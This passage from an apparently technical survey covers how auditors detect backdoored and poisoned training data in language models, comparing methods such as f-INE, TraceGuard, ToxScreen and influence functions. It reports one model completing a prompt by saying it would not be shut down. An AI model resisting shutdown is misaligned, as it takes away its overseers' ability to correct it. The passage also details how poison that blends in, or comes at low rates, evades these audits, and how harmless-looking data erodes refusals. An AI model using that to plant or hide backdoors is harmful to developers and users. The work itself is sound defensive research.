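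*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduced an earlier method, GraCeFul, which compresses the gradients of all the examples and clusters them. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GraCeFul missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, and at most 8 of 500 in the other datasets. But it flagged no clean examples, and the poison it missed was too little to keep the backdoor working. An investigator looking for what somebody planted might prefer it at this poison rate. It did badly when one group was very small or absent. It discarded almost half of the examples in a version of WebQA without poison, and it became unreliable when more than half of the data was poison.

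The same tests included CUBE, which clusters activations instead of gradients. CUBE found at least 98% of the poisoned examples, but it also flagged between 9% and 48% of the clean ones. On this data, gradients separated poisoned from clean examples better than activations did. The choice of layer also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues computed the entropy for certain weights in the middle of the network, the automatic threshold flagged every example.

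Zhao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left pretraining to further research. Their attacks were also limited to one behaviour, ending the answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The comparison included one defence that works on text, which deletes unexpected words from prompts, and 12 of the 16 attacks still succeeded more than half the time against it. But the identical invitation appeared in a tenth of the answers, so a simple count of repeated phrases would probably have found it.

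The invitation also made the answers longer. The gradient for the output layer is a sum of one term per token, so extra tokens may raise the entropy by themselves. The experiments don't show whether the score would also pick out examples like the insecure code, where the answers share no phrase and aren't longer than secure ones.

### Planted opinions

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, planted an attitude instead of a phrase. They took LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples, and added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers for each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B gave 40% more negative responses about Biden and 60% more about abortion. The auditor already knows about this behaviour and uses ten multiple-choice questions on each topic as queries for data attribution.

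Attribution scores can change from one training run to the next. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the same image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. f-INE therefore defines influence through a statistical test of whether an example's effect stands out from the randomness of training.

The method takes measurements at many points during training, 100 in the main experiment. At each point it measures how well the gradient of a query matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, and of a random batch that doesn't. This produces two collections of values. The method then tries different cut-offs between them and counts the errors. If α is the share of one collection on the wrong side of the cut-off and β is the share of the other, the score is

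μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With α and β both at 16%, μ is about 1 − (−1) = 2, as for two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. If the collections overlap completely, μ is 0. The method keeps the largest value, positive or negative, that any cut-off gives.

LESS, the method that Panda and colleagues used for comparison, averages the match between gradients over the course of training, so it can miss an example that has a strong effect at only a few points. One planted example paired a request for a story about Biden's childhood with a mostly warm answer that ended by doubting his sincerity. The example scored 2.64 with f-INE, which put it in the top 10% of the dataset, and 0.04 with LESS.

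For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of the planted instructions in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. An auditor who read that top 20%, a little over 200 examples, would find about 30 of the 50 planted ones and leave about 20 in the dataset. On mislabelled digits, f-INE was practically no better than TracIn, so allowing for the randomness of training doesn't always help.

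An auditor with ten questions about Biden could also have searched the data for his name, which appears in both of the planted Biden instructions that Panda and colleagues reproduce. The topic triggers the behaviour in this attack, so an auditor who has the queries also knows the trigger. An auditor with no suspicion about Biden would have neither the queries nor the search term.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) requires the auditor to know less about the behaviour. The attacks it tests make a model write distorted summaries without any trigger. The auditor fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and ranks the training examples by their influence on a validation set, then checks only the most influential ones for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and demographic bias. Across nine models and six datasets, between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were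 poisoned. The auditor doesn't need an example of a bad summary, but does have to choose content checks that cover the kind of harm the attacker intended.

### Pictures with text

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) audits collections of pictures and captions without training a model on them. The auditor does not know the backdoor's behaviour, its trigger, or how much of the data is poisoned. Two fixed encoders turn the pictures and captions into embeddings, and the audit finds the ten nearest neighbours of each embedding.

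In clean data, pictures that resemble a photograph of a dog usually have captions about dogs. The images closest to a poisoned pair may show one thing while the captions closest to it describe another. TraceGuard uses four features to measure this mismatch. Two more measure how often the caption's most common phrase occurs in the whole collection and how much the mismatch shrinks if one phrase is deleted. All six are based on the idea that a small set of poisoned pairs can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, which should leave a pattern across the collection even if every pair looks normal.

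The method converts the six features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It then looks for a cut-off that separates the suspect pairs, which have high counts, from the rest. If many of the suspect pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, the method can instead remove all pairs with that phrase.

Li and colleagues ran 19 attacks, and TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. A content audit called VDC, which uses a vision-language model to check whether each picture fits its text, removed 47% of the poisoned pairs and 23% of the clean ones. The difference was largest for attacks such as Shadowcast, whose poisoned pairs look plausible. TraceGuard caught all of these pairs, while VDC caught 14%. This is good evidence that an audit of embeddings can find poison that a content audit misses.

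Part of TraceGuard's success comes from features of the text itself. Li and colleagues repeated five of the attacks with groups of features removed. With all the features, no attack succeeded more than 3.2% of the time. Without the two text features, the attacks succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, and without two of the mismatch features, they succeeded 49% to 100% of the time.

Finding most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Removing all of it brought the rate down to 1.6%. GraCeFul missed a similar share of the poison in WebQA, but the backdoor disappeared, so a developer can't tell from recall alone whether the remaining data is safe.

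TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the pairs in collections without poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources, so a flagged pair is weak evidence of an attack. Against another attack, BadCLIP++, it found all the poison in the main test but missed it at every poisoning rate below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. In general, poison designed to blend in with clean data weakens defences that rely on separating the two.

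### When the training data is unavailable

Many companies release a model without its training data, and an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. In either case, an auditor has to look for the planted behaviour in the model itself.

*Localize-and-Detect* addresses poison that takes effect on a particular task. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala in most of its poems but otherwise behave normally. The auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content, but has the model from before fine-tuning and a list of 141 tasks that includes the affected one.

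The first stage gives both models the same prompts from every task and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. It selects the three tasks with the largest differences for the second stage. Harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too, so the second stage samples 90 responses from each model on each of these tasks. It looks for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model uses often and the original never uses, and raises an alarm if one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

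The main test used 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of them. Many of the attacks had barely worked. In 53 of the models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, and the audit identified the task for 45 of these. Two of the successful attacks it missed had planted the word "Birds" in poetry, where the original model also used it. The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

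The first stage is essential. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. They also tried to find the task from differences in the models' internal activations, which worked no better than comparing their outputs.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not know the trigger and has neither the training data nor a trusted version of the model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful requests as safe, and others become negative, either in general or about one person.

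The simplest search worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every token where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that an auditor can often recognize a trigger once it is on the list, which is easier than finding one. If the trigger were a long phrase or a style of writing, no practical list would cover all the possibilities.

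The alternative is to use gradients to construct a string that causes the behaviour. This never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also complicate the token search. 97% of the random tokens made one Qwen model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

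Hughes and colleagues used a measurement inside the model to help distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks. They took a direction in the activations that represents refusal, or another behaviour of concern, and measured how much a small change to the input alters the gradient of the model's position along that direction. Planted triggers reduced this sensitivity, while most jailbreaks had less effect on it. When the researchers kept only the tokens that both produced the behaviour and reduced the sensitivity, they removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the real triggers.

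An auditor may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. One Llama model learned its backdoor from several phrases for Joe Biden, but phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who guessed roughly the right subject would have exposed this backdoor but been misled about whom the attacker had in mind.

### Results by what the auditor knew

None of the auditors knew the trigger in advance, except that the topic and trigger overlapped in the Biden experiment. The table groups the results by whether the auditors knew the behaviour.

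| Auditor knew | Method | Tested on | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Spectral signatures | 18 backdoors in CIFAR-10, at two doses | 77–100% of the poison | Many, since it removes pictures from every class |
| Neither | Activation clustering | 8 attacks on CIFAR-10 | Almost no effect on 4 of the attacks | – |
| Neither | GradSentry | 4 question-and-answer sets | 100% of the poison | Up to 10% of clean examples |
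| Neither | GraCeFul | The same 4 sets | 89–100% of the poison | None at a 10% poison rate |
| Neither | TraceGuard | 19 attacks on pictures with text | 98% of the poison on average | 5% of clean pairs on average |
| Neither | Localize-and-Detect | 108 poisoned models | The right task in 56 models | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Kinds of harm to check for | Influence, then content checks | Summaries | No comparable figure | 8–15% of flagged examples |
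| Behaviour | f-INE | 50 planted instructions about Biden | Over 60% in the top 20% | – |
| Behaviour | LESS | The same instructions | 44% in the top 20% | – |
| Behaviour | Token search | 28 combinations of model and attack | The trigger in first place in 14 | Many jailbreaks |

The table does not show that knowing the behaviour makes an audit less successful, because no experiment tested audits with and without that knowledge on the same poison. The auditors who knew neither mostly faced poison with an obvious pattern, such as the same link in every answer, while f-INE was tested on varied texts that shared a slant.

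The poison rates were also high, with poison making up at least 1% of the training data in the experiments on language models. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents can backdoor a model, but they would make up at least 1% of the corpus only if it had 25,000 documents or fewer.

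## Tests by retraining and by controlled corpora

An audit can find planted poison without measuring its effect on the model, since a repeated phrase may be enough to identify the poisoned examples. An attribution score, however, predicts how the model would behave if it had been trained without a given example. Researchers can check this prediction by retraining without some examples and comparing the results. Some remove random subsets of the data and test whether the scores predict how the model's outputs change. Others remove all the text that teaches the model one particular thing, confirm that a new model no longer learns it, and test whether the scores identify the removed text.

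### The linear datamodeling score

Removing a single example usually changes a model so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) therefore tests predictions about groups. For one query, such as the loss on a particular answer, it takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each missing the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
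2. Train a model on each subset and measure the query's value.
3. Predict each value by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 1 means that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the order is no better than chance. Researchers usually average the correlation over many queries.

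In a small example, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is their mean, 4. The influence function predicts that removing the numbers one at a time would change the mean by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5. The table shows the sum of these predictions for each pair of numbers removed.

| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
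| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 10 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

Every prediction is half the true change, but the order is right, so the LDS is 1. If a method swapped the scores of the 2 and the 3, the first two rows would trade places in its ranking, as would the last two, and the LDS would fall to 0.89. A high LDS is evidence that the scores rank effects correctly, but not that they predict the size of those effects.

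### Near-perfect scores on small removals

Ilyas and Engstrom used the LDS to test MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. They retrained a small image classifier, a ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 with random 1% subsets left out. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on subsets of an instruction dataset and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the other two methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude.

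The test suits MAGIC particularly well because each retraining run repeats the original exactly, apart from the missing examples. Earlier methods predict the average result of a training recipe, so part of the gap may come from evaluating them on one specific run. MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of missing examples grows towards 20%, because it extrapolates linearly.

The random choice of missing examples matters more for an audit. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% subset includes two or three of them. The LDS then tests predictions about removing a few poisoned documents along with many unrelated ones, while the auditor wants to know what would happen without all 250. Gunn's argument that adding up individual influences fails for closely related examples applies here, even when the LDS is near-perfect.

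### Much lower scores in pretraining

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on language models that they had pretrained themselves, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method, also called STRIDE, uses activations instead of gradients. It divides the training examples into many overlapping groups, so that each example belongs to several. For each group, it trains a steering operator, a small add-on that shifts the model's activations while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The operator is trained to make the group's texts more probable without changing the predictions for other texts, so it imitates the effect of extra training on that group.

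To attribute a query, STRIDE switches on one operator at a time and records how much the loss on the query changes. In the largest setting this gives 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million examples, which is normally far too few to work out each example's influence. STRIDE therefore relies on the assumption that only a few dozen examples matter to any one query. If only the operators for groups 3, 40 and 812 change the loss, the most likely explanation is an example that belongs to all three groups, because hardly any examples do. A sparse regression applies this reasoning to all the measurements at once and sets most influences to exactly zero. In the pretrained models, typically only 53 to 56 examples had any remaining influence on a query.

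The table gives the LDS on 500 queries. Each score rests on 256 subsets that kept only 30% of the training data.

| Method | What it compares | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Effects of steering operators | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | Embeddings from an encoder trained for attribution | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – |
| LoGra | Gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
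| GTE | Embeddings from an ordinary text encoder | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| RDS | Activations | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

STRIDE did best at every size, and for the largest model it took about 10 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. But a rank correlation of 0.167 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the true ranking. The scores also varied widely between queries, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for the largest model, so the predictions for many queries were nearly useless. On the largest model, GTE, which measures text similarity without using the model under audit, predicted the effects of retraining better than LoGra, a gradient method.

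These figures aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's, because removing 70% of the data is a much harder case for any method that adds up individual influences. MAGIC would also be impractical here, since each query would take several times the compute of pretraining.

A second test gave even less support. Dagli and colleagues trained each model for a single step on the highest-ranked examples for a query and compared the effect with that of a step on random examples. The difference in the query's average log-probability per token was never more than 0.013. They interpret the mostly negative differences as a success, but under their formula, a negative difference means the random examples helped more.

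Fine-tuning results were mixed. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.24 on three instruction sets, and AirRep beat it on one of them. On a fourth set, about safety, STRIDE scored 0.40 and AirRep scored 0.46, but those two scores are based on only five subsets.

### Removing a grammatical rule or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues directly tested whether the examples at the top of a ranking are related to the behaviour, which the LDS doesn't measure. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and trained one GPT-2 model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If only the first model learned the rule, it must have depended on the sentences that were removed for the second, and a good attribution method should retrieve them.

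The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In the larger training runs, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four rules. The models still mostly got the fourth right, which covers quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples, and the rule was also easy to learn.

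Facts were much harder to remove. A model knew a fact if it chose the right answer for all three wordings of a question. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. Some answers improved, for instance because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. For the retrieval test, the researchers kept only the facts that the full model knew and the filtered model didn't, which left 52 facts for the first corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

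They then ranked training sentences with three attribution methods: plain gradient similarity, K-FAC, and TrackStar, which was designed for pretraining corpora. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct member of a pair minus its influence on the wrong one. For comparison, they did the same with BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words. The table gives the highest top-10 precision among the three attribution methods.

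| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Precision in the top 10 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions (wh-islands) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
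| Facts, openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | Up to 26% | Lower |

BM25 got a perfect result for reflexives because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting their scores therefore picks out sentences with the word "himself", which are the ones the auditor wants. The same subtraction hurt BM25 on facts, because it leaves only the word "France", and most sentences about France don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

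Using only the correct sentence from each pair gave similar rankings for quantifiers, questions and facts, but both sentences were essential for reflexives and for words that need a negation. An auditor rarely has such a well-matched pair. An auditor investigating the insecure-code model could compare the hitman answer with the original model's answer to the same question, but the two would differ in much more than harmfulness.

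Most of the other sentences in the top 10 were at least loosely related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could provide partial support. When K-FAC ranked Wikipedia sentences for facts, 66% of the top 10 mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the total and overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Auditors who use this common adjustment can expect many short fragments near the top of the list.

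The study is the most direct test of what influence functions retrieve from pretraining data, but it covers only GPT-2 models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with one random seed. The researchers searched a sample of five million sentences rather than the whole corpus, and for facts they added all the relevant sentences to this sample. A real audit would include more irrelevant sentences that could push the relevant ones out of the top 10, so precision on a full corpus could well be lower.

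### Influential text that looks irrelevant

A sentence that counts as a miss in this kind of test may still have influenced the model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked for such influence by retraining. They trained language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked every sentence by influence with EK-FAC and selected the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without the selected sentences, keeping the same initial parameters and data order.

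Removing the influential sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, in the five cases where the corpus had enough of them. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another by only 0.3.

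One phenomenon concerns sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where "themselves" must agree with "patients" and not with the nearer noun. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a plural subject and a matching pronoun but no clause between them. In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, influential sentences met the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

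This is good evidence that influence functions can identify text that affects a model, because the researchers removed the text, compared the result with controls, and tested on sentence pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. However, the test sentences came from templates with a small vocabulary, and the largest drops tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon.

The result is encouraging for audits of value-shaping data, since the insecure code contains no instance of the behaviour it causes. But it also means that an audit is hard to check by reading the data. Sentences that contained the phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential, with a median of 5.7%. A reader looking for the phenomenon would have dismissed most of a list that retraining showed to be useful. For the same reason, Sindlinger and colleagues' precision figures may understate how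 often the methods were right.

### Similar text that had no effect

Text can also resemble a behaviour without having caused it. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web text mixed with problems from a mathematics benchmark, each copied 100 times. The resulting models solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems and about one in ten of the others. With a leaked problem as the query, AirRep's encoder found the copy in the training data 92% of the time. Its success rate was similar for problems the model had memorized (90%) and those it hadn't (94%), so the encoder matched identical text whether or not the text had affected the model.

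LoGra, which uses the model's gradients, placed 62% of the copies among the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Strongly negative scores need explaining, because they imply that training on a problem made the model worse at it. In one model, 12 of the 45 leaked problems had such scores, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed them.

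Without retraining, it can be impossible to tell similarity from influence. When Dagli and colleagues had OLMo-2-7B complete a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, the model wrote that it would not be shut down. The text that STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice for federal contractors on coping with a government shutdown. That text may have helped produce the answer, or it may only share a word with the prompt.

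Jiao and colleagues made their search for unsafe training examples harder by adding examples in which a model refuses a harmful request. These look much like the unsafe examples, but training on them should have the opposite effect. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision measured at each unsafe example down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01, because fewer than 1% of the examples are unsafe.

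| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B data | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard (a classifier that reads the text) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Activation similarity scored almost perfectly until refusals were added to the corpus. LESS, which uses gradients, lost about as large a share of its score, although gradients should in principle separate refusals from unsafe text because they describe what the model would learn. The content audit's score hardly changed. An auditor looking for unsafe text that a classifier can recognize would do better to start with the classifier.

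Attribution did better when the wording was misleading. In a test on facts, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training texts, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words no longer identified the relevant texts. For a small Pythia model, LESS ranked 50% of the relevant texts in the top 50, compared with 38% for similarity of activations and 31% for BM25. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best gradient method and similarity of activations tied at 63%, while BM25 reached 31%.

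Different methods of choosing data for further pretraining gave similar results. Models trained on data chosen by gradient similarity averaged 50.3% across a set of benchmarks, the same as with BM25, while models trained on random data averaged 49.8%. A classifier for educational value gave 50.6%, and gradient similarity took about ten times as much compute. No method was best on every task.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an older and more pessimistic study that should be read with the previous point in mind. The researchers fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters on 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones. Given a harmful answer, influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 21% for Mistral, while similarity of activations did so at least 96% of the time. In a backdoor test,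 influence methods ranked an example with the right trigger first in 72% to 82% of cases when the data contained one trigger, but in only 16% to 43% when it contained five. Similarity of activations stayed above 95%.

Li and colleagues assumed, plausibly, that the harmful examples, or those with the same trigger, were the most influential. They didn't check this by removing those examples, so a method can score well on their test by finding similar text. Their influence methods also used raw dot products of gradients, which Jiao and colleagues found generally less reliable than dot products of gradients scaled to length one.

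They gave three reasons for the failure: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. To support the third, they showed that harmful and benign fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, although only the harmful data destroyed its safety training. But distance is the wrong measure, because influence also depends on the direction of the change. Later retraining results from Dai and colleagues show that influence functions can work on much smaller language models, but not that they can find harmful data in models as large as Llama 2.

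### When many examples teach the same thing

Retraining can also make a correct audit look wrong. Suppose a backdoor works whenever the corpus contains at least 100 poisoned documents, and an attacker has planted 250. If an auditor with a perfect ranking removes the top document, or even the top 50, at least 200 poisoned documents remain and the backdoor works as well as before. It fails only once the auditor has removed 151. A developer who stopped at 50 might conclude that the ranking was worthless, although all 50 documents removed were poisoned.

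Similarly, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in one attack but hardly reduced the attack's success. In Sindlinger and colleagues' study, most of the studied facts that the full model knew survived the removal of every sentence that stated them. Related facts and general tendencies in the answers may have been enough for the model to answer correctly.

Redundancy can also lower the influence scores, because no single document adds much to a backdoor that is already as strong as it can get. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss sentences that matter only as a group.

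An auditor can reduce the problem by removing whole clusters of similar examples instead of a fixed number from the top of the ranking. Measuring the probability of the bad answer also helps, because it may start to fall before the answer disappears. Retraining with larger and larger groups removed would show how much of the data the behaviour depends on, but every step takes another training run.

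## Experiments on data that shifts a model's values

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat many times, so researchers can test whether the top-ranked examples gave a model a harmful trait. Many of these tests use emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Betley and colleagues first produced it with insecure code, and other researchers have since produced it with bad medical, legal and career advice. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a leading explanation is that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that the flawed examples strengthen the malicious ones. Under this explanation, a model that writes insecure code because it has adopted a malicious persona may also cause harm in other ways,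 such as by recommending a hitman.

In most of the experiments, researchers retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples and measure the trait again, usually by having a judge model grade answers to open-ended questions. They may also train on the highest-scoring examples alone, which should strengthen the trait. Removing the same number of examples at random shows how much of any change comes from having less data.

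### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used an early version of this design in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, before emergent misalignment was discovered. Knowing that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, they looked for the examples responsible in Alpaca and Dolly, two popular instruction sets, after using keywords to remove harmful content and refusals. Their reference set contained only ten requests about illegal activities, with answers that comply.

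One of their methods picks the examples whose activations are most similar to those of the harmful answers. The other compares gradients, using only the first ten tokens of each answer, because these usually reveal whether a model is refusing. It also uses refusals of the same ten requests. If *g* is a training example's gradient, and *g*ₕ and *g*ₛ are the average gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals, the example's score is

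*g* · *g*ₕ − *g* · *g*ₛ.

Subtracting the second term removes whatever the harmful answers and the refusals have in common. Suppose a gradient has two components, one for writing fluent English and one for complying with requests, and that *g*ₕ is (5, 1) and *g*ₛ is (5, −1). An example with the gradient (1, 0) teaches only English, and one with (0, 1) teaches only compliance. Scored against the harmful answers alone, they get 5 and 1, which wrongly ranks the English example first. Subtracting the refusals changes the scores to 0 and 2.

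He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples and tested each resulting model on 520 harmful requests. The original model complied with none of them. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models fully complied.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest gradient score, refusals subtracted | 66.5% | 53.3% |
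| Lowest gradient score, refusals subtracted | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Highest gradient score, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest gradient score, harmful answers only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples led to 65.8% compliance, so the harmless-looking examples from Alpaca did about as much damage. Without the refusals, the gradient ranking did not work on Alpaca and was reversed on Dolly. Activations were less reliable than gradients across datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on the 100 examples most similar to the harmful answers led to 18.3% compliance, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar.

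Many of the selected examples were lists or sums. When the researchers rewrote the answers in a random selection as lists, compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, which suggests that the list format was itself a cause. They suspect that such answers teach the model to begin with something like "1." instead of "I'm sorry". A content audit could have caught some of this data with a keyword search for lists, but only after the audit of the model's internals had shown that lists were worth looking for.

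### Replacing the test answer with a trait

When an audit uses a reference answer, the answer's wording affects the results along with its harmfulness. Kowal and colleagues give the example of an answer about violent revenge that also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers' alternative, Concept Influence, traced it to texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

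Concept Influence changes one part of the influence formula *q* · *H*⁻¹*g*. Instead of the gradient of the loss on a test answer, *q* is the gradient of the model's activation along a trait direction *v*, such as "evil", while it processes a test text *x*. This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, but four simplifications turn it into something much cheaper:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves *q* · *g*.
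2. Write both gradients in terms of the activations at one layer. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix of how much each activation on text *x* changes with each parameter. Then *q* = *J*(*x*)ᵀ*v* and *g* = *J*(*z*)ᵀ*h*, where *h* is the gradient of the loss on the training example *z* with respect to its activations. The score becomes *v* · *Mh*, with *M* = *J*(*x*)*J*(*z*)ᵀ.
3. Replace *M* with the identity matrix too. *M* describes how a change in the activations on the training example carries over to the test text, so this step assumes that it carries over unchanged. The test text drops out, and the score is *v* · *h*.
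4. Replace *h* with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer that the model would have written itself.

The result is called the projection difference:

*v* · [*a*(prompt, training answer) − *a*(prompt, model's own answer)].

Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, *v* · *a*, which is the plain projection onto the trait direction. The fourth step is an analogy, not a derivation. It relies on the idea that training moves the model from its own answer towards the training answer, so the model has more to learn when the two are further apart.

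The projection difference and the vector filter can rank training examples differently. Suppose one training answer scores 5 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.5. A second training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, 5 to 3, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, 4 to 0.5, because the model already behaves much like the first.

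The vector filter, a projection, took 57 seconds for 1,000 training examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to invert the Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds because the model also had to write its own answers. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and more than 13 days with influence functions.

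### Retraining on half-flawed data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half good and half flawed, covering political opinions, code, medical advice and school maths. One flawed maths answer treats "half as many clips" as twice as many. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed different shares of the data according to each ranking, and retrained.

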